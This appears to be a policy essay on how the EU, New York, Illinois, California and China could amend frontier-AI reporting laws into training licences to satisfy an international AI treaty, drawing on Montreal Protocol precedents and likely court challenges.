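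To amend its existing notification or registration rule, a legislature would add a standstill that makes developers wait for a decision, a power to refuse, and an offence of going ahead without approval. The United States carried out the Montreal Protocol by building on an older law. In 1977 Congress had used the Clean Air Act to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) broad power to regulate anything that might damage the ozone layer. In August 1988 the EPA used that power to bar companies from producing more of the main ozone-destroying chemicals than their allowances from the agency permitted. Congress added fuller controls to the act in 1990.

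The EPA could move quickly because the existing clause already let it issue prohibitions. The AI laws give officials much narrower powers, so the legislature would have to amend those laws or pass a licensing statute first.

*A separate statute.* The rocket launch of 1982 satisfied the Outer Space Treaty, but the company had to deal with several agencies, none of which had a law written for the purpose. Two years later Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act, which let companies get a launch licence from a single department. A separate AI statute could cover things that fit badly into existing laws, such as military projects, chip clusters and declarations to the treaty body. The transparency laws could stay in force alongside it.

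Amending an existing law is better than writing a licensing statute where the law already applies to companies while they are training models, as in New York and Illinois. Amendment is a poor choice where the law covers something else, such as China's filing rules for public services, because a training licence would have almost nothing in common with the rest of the text.

### The smallest change in each jurisdiction

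The European Commission can move the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. Under the text the Commission has published, it can also use delegated acts to update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate models below the threshold. These changes would affect which developers must notify and take on the extra duties, but not whether they must wait for approval. The Commission cannot add that requirement by delegated act, because the EU's treaties allow such acts to alter only "non-essential elements" of a law, and turning a notice into a licence would plainly alter an essential one.

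To require a licence before training, the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 52 of the EU AI Act, on a proposal from the Commission. The shortest useful amendment would require developers to notify the Commission a fixed time before training, forbid them to start until it agreed, and list the grounds for refusal. It would also have to apply to training in the EU whether or not the developer meant to sell the model there. In the meantime, the Commission could ask signatories of the Code of Practice to wait for its agreement before training, but that would not cover Meta, which did not sign.

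New York's office might be able to get notice of every large training run without new legislation. If its form asked developers to list planned runs, as suggested earlier, each new run would arguably be a material change that required the developer to renew its statement. Starting a run without renewing would be unlawful because the developer would no longer have a current statement. Developers would object that the statute lists only corporate details, but the office could cite its power to consider additional reporting requirements.

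The office, which is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, could not give itself the power to refuse a licence. The department did once create a licence by regulation, the "BitLicense" that virtual currency businesses have needed since 2015. But it relied on broad powers over financial products, and training an AI model is not a financial product. New York's highest court held in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) that an agency may not use a general mandate to settle policy questions that belong to the legislature.

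The New York legislature could create a licence for companies with a short amendment to section 1428, which forbids development without a statement "filed with the office". The amendment would change this to "approved by the office" and add a clause setting out the grounds for refusal and a deadline. To license each training run, the statement would also have to describe the run. The legislature would need to drop the revenue test for licensing and raise the penalty of $1,000 a day. The first version of the RAISE Act had general fines of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the present ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

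Illinois could make the same change to section 18 of its act. Its agency, like New York's office, decides what a disclosure statement must contain, but the act gives it no general power to make rules. The legislature should also add the words "intends to use" to its definition of a frontier developer, as California and New York do in theirs, because without those words a company partway through a training run could more easily avoid the law.

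California has no register to convert, and SB 53 gives its officials no general power to make rules. The legislature would need to add a section that forbids frontier training without approval and names an agency to grant it. An existing clause could bring a treaty's threshold to the legislature's attention. According to the text that AGORA publishes, when the Department of Technology recommends updates each year, it must take into account thresholds in international standards, and must align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes.

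Amending the three state laws would help the United States comply with the treaty only if a federal law used those states' offices. The FRONTIER bill in Congress copies New York's registration rule for the whole country, so adding an approval requirement to the bill would achieve more than amending all three state laws.

China could create a licence without its legislature. The cyberspace authorities cannot do so by ministerial rule, but the State Council can by administrative regulation. The smallest sufficient change would be a short regulation that forbids training above the treaty's threshold without a permit and states who grants permits, on what grounds, and the penalty for training without one. The State Council has changed its regulations for a treaty before. In 2021 China accepted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol covering hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of powerful greenhouse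 gases, and in December 2023 the State Council extended its 2010 regulation on ozone-depleting substances to include them.

For military training runs, the State Council could issue the regulation jointly with the Central Military Commission, as Chinese law allows for matters of national defence. Meanwhile, the cyberspace authorities could ask companies to report large runs, since a reporting duty is not a licence. They would need to find a basis for that duty in existing law.

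### Speed and staff

Recognition could take effect on the day the treaty does, whereas amendments take months. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment to the RAISE Act was introduced on 6 January 2026 and signed 80 days later, on 27 March. But the governor and the sponsor had settled the substance beforehand, and the Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first voted on it. California passed SB 53 in under nine months. The EU took about eight months over the Digital Omnibus and more than three years over the AI Act. The longer time is probably the better guide for Europe, because the Omnibus mostly postponed duties and a licence would add one.

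The time it takes to pass a licensing law is a weaker objection than it seems, because treaties usually take longer. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that a UN group of experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The permanent UN body that succeeded it still cannot make binding rules. A state that began drafting its statute when treaty negotiations opened would probably finish it before the treaty was agreed.

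A licensing office would need skilled staff more than a large staff. By Epoch's figures, which are probably too low, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have produced fewer than twenty applications worldwide over several years.

Amending an existing law has the drawback of giving the licensing decision to whichever office already holds the files. In California and Illinois those are emergency management agencies, which have little reason to employ anyone who can assess a training plan. In New York it is a department with long experience of licensing banks and insurers. A separate statute could choose or create a better-suited body. The US government's testing centre has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. It therefore already has access to much of what a licensing office would want to see. Those agreements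 are voluntary, so a statute would have to replace them with a legal duty.

### Challenges in court

Stretching an old law to cover a new problem is the riskiest course. In 2015 the EPA used the Clean Air Act's ozone provisions to restrict HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. A federal appeals court held in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017) that the agency could not require companies that had already switched to HFCs to replace them. Congress passed a separate law on HFCs in 2020, almost two years before the Senate agreed to the treaty amendment that covers them. The EPA lost several years by relying on the older statute. An AI office that tried to infer a power to refuse licenses from a reporting law would deserve to lose in court too.

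A clear statute would still attract lawsuits. Developers could challenge a state law as an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. MultiState thinks New York's act has some protection because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, a limit that California's law lacks. Developers might also argue that a licence requirement violates free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, although the full court withdrew that opinion before rehearing the case. A licence to train should be easier to defend than a licence to publish a model's weights, because it restricts the use of a very large computer before there is anything to publish. Firm deadlines for licensing decisions and quick access to a judge would also make either licence easier to defend.

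None of this is a good reason to prefer recognition. Nobody would sue over it because it would not require anybody to do anything.

### The risk that the treaty shrinks to fit the laws

The most serious danger in the argument that existing laws are sufficient is that it could weaken the treaty before anyone signs it. If the main governments want to avoid new legislation, they can ask for a treaty that their present laws already satisfy. It would require parties to "regulate" AI development instead of "license" it, and every party would comply without changing anything.

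The origins of the present laws suggest that this could easily happen. CSIS describes the measures they share as the "minimum common denominator" acceptable to those involved, and says much the same companies advised legislators in every jurisdiction. A treaty copied from those laws would therefore also leave out whatever the companies had persuaded legislators to drop. Companies would not be the only ones pressing for a weak text, since the US president's science adviser rejected any centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

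Defenders of a modest treaty can reasonably reply that it can be strengthened later. The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Less than three years later, the parties agreed to end that use altogether. They could do this because the protocol lets them tighten the controls on listed chemicals by a vote that binds every party, with no new round of ratifications. A weak AI treaty without such a clause might stay weak, and a dangerous training run could happen while it did.

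A second reply is that the largest powers don't have to write the first draft. The proposal for joint market rules that PYMNTS summarises also calls for middle powers to agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Those countries have few frontier developers to protect, so it is easier for them to call for licensing. But they can't make the United States or China accept it, and a licensing treaty without those two would miss most of the training it was meant to control.

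The Indian Express article argues for several layers of oversight rather than a single treaty. Countries with frontier laboratories would pass binding national laws, agreed capability thresholds would trigger tests before release, and inspectors would monitor compute only for the most capable systems. That might be easier to negotiate, but the tests would come after training, and the national laws would still need to include a power to refuse licenses.

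Negotiators could also recognise existing laws temporarily. The treaty would define a licence by its three features, so that no party could relabel a notification as a licence. It would accept listed national laws for a fixed period, perhaps two years, if each state reported every large training run it knew of during that time. After that, a state would be in breach if its companies could still start such a run without permission. Two years would be enough for New York to amend its law or for China's State Council to issue a regulation, but would be tight for the EU.
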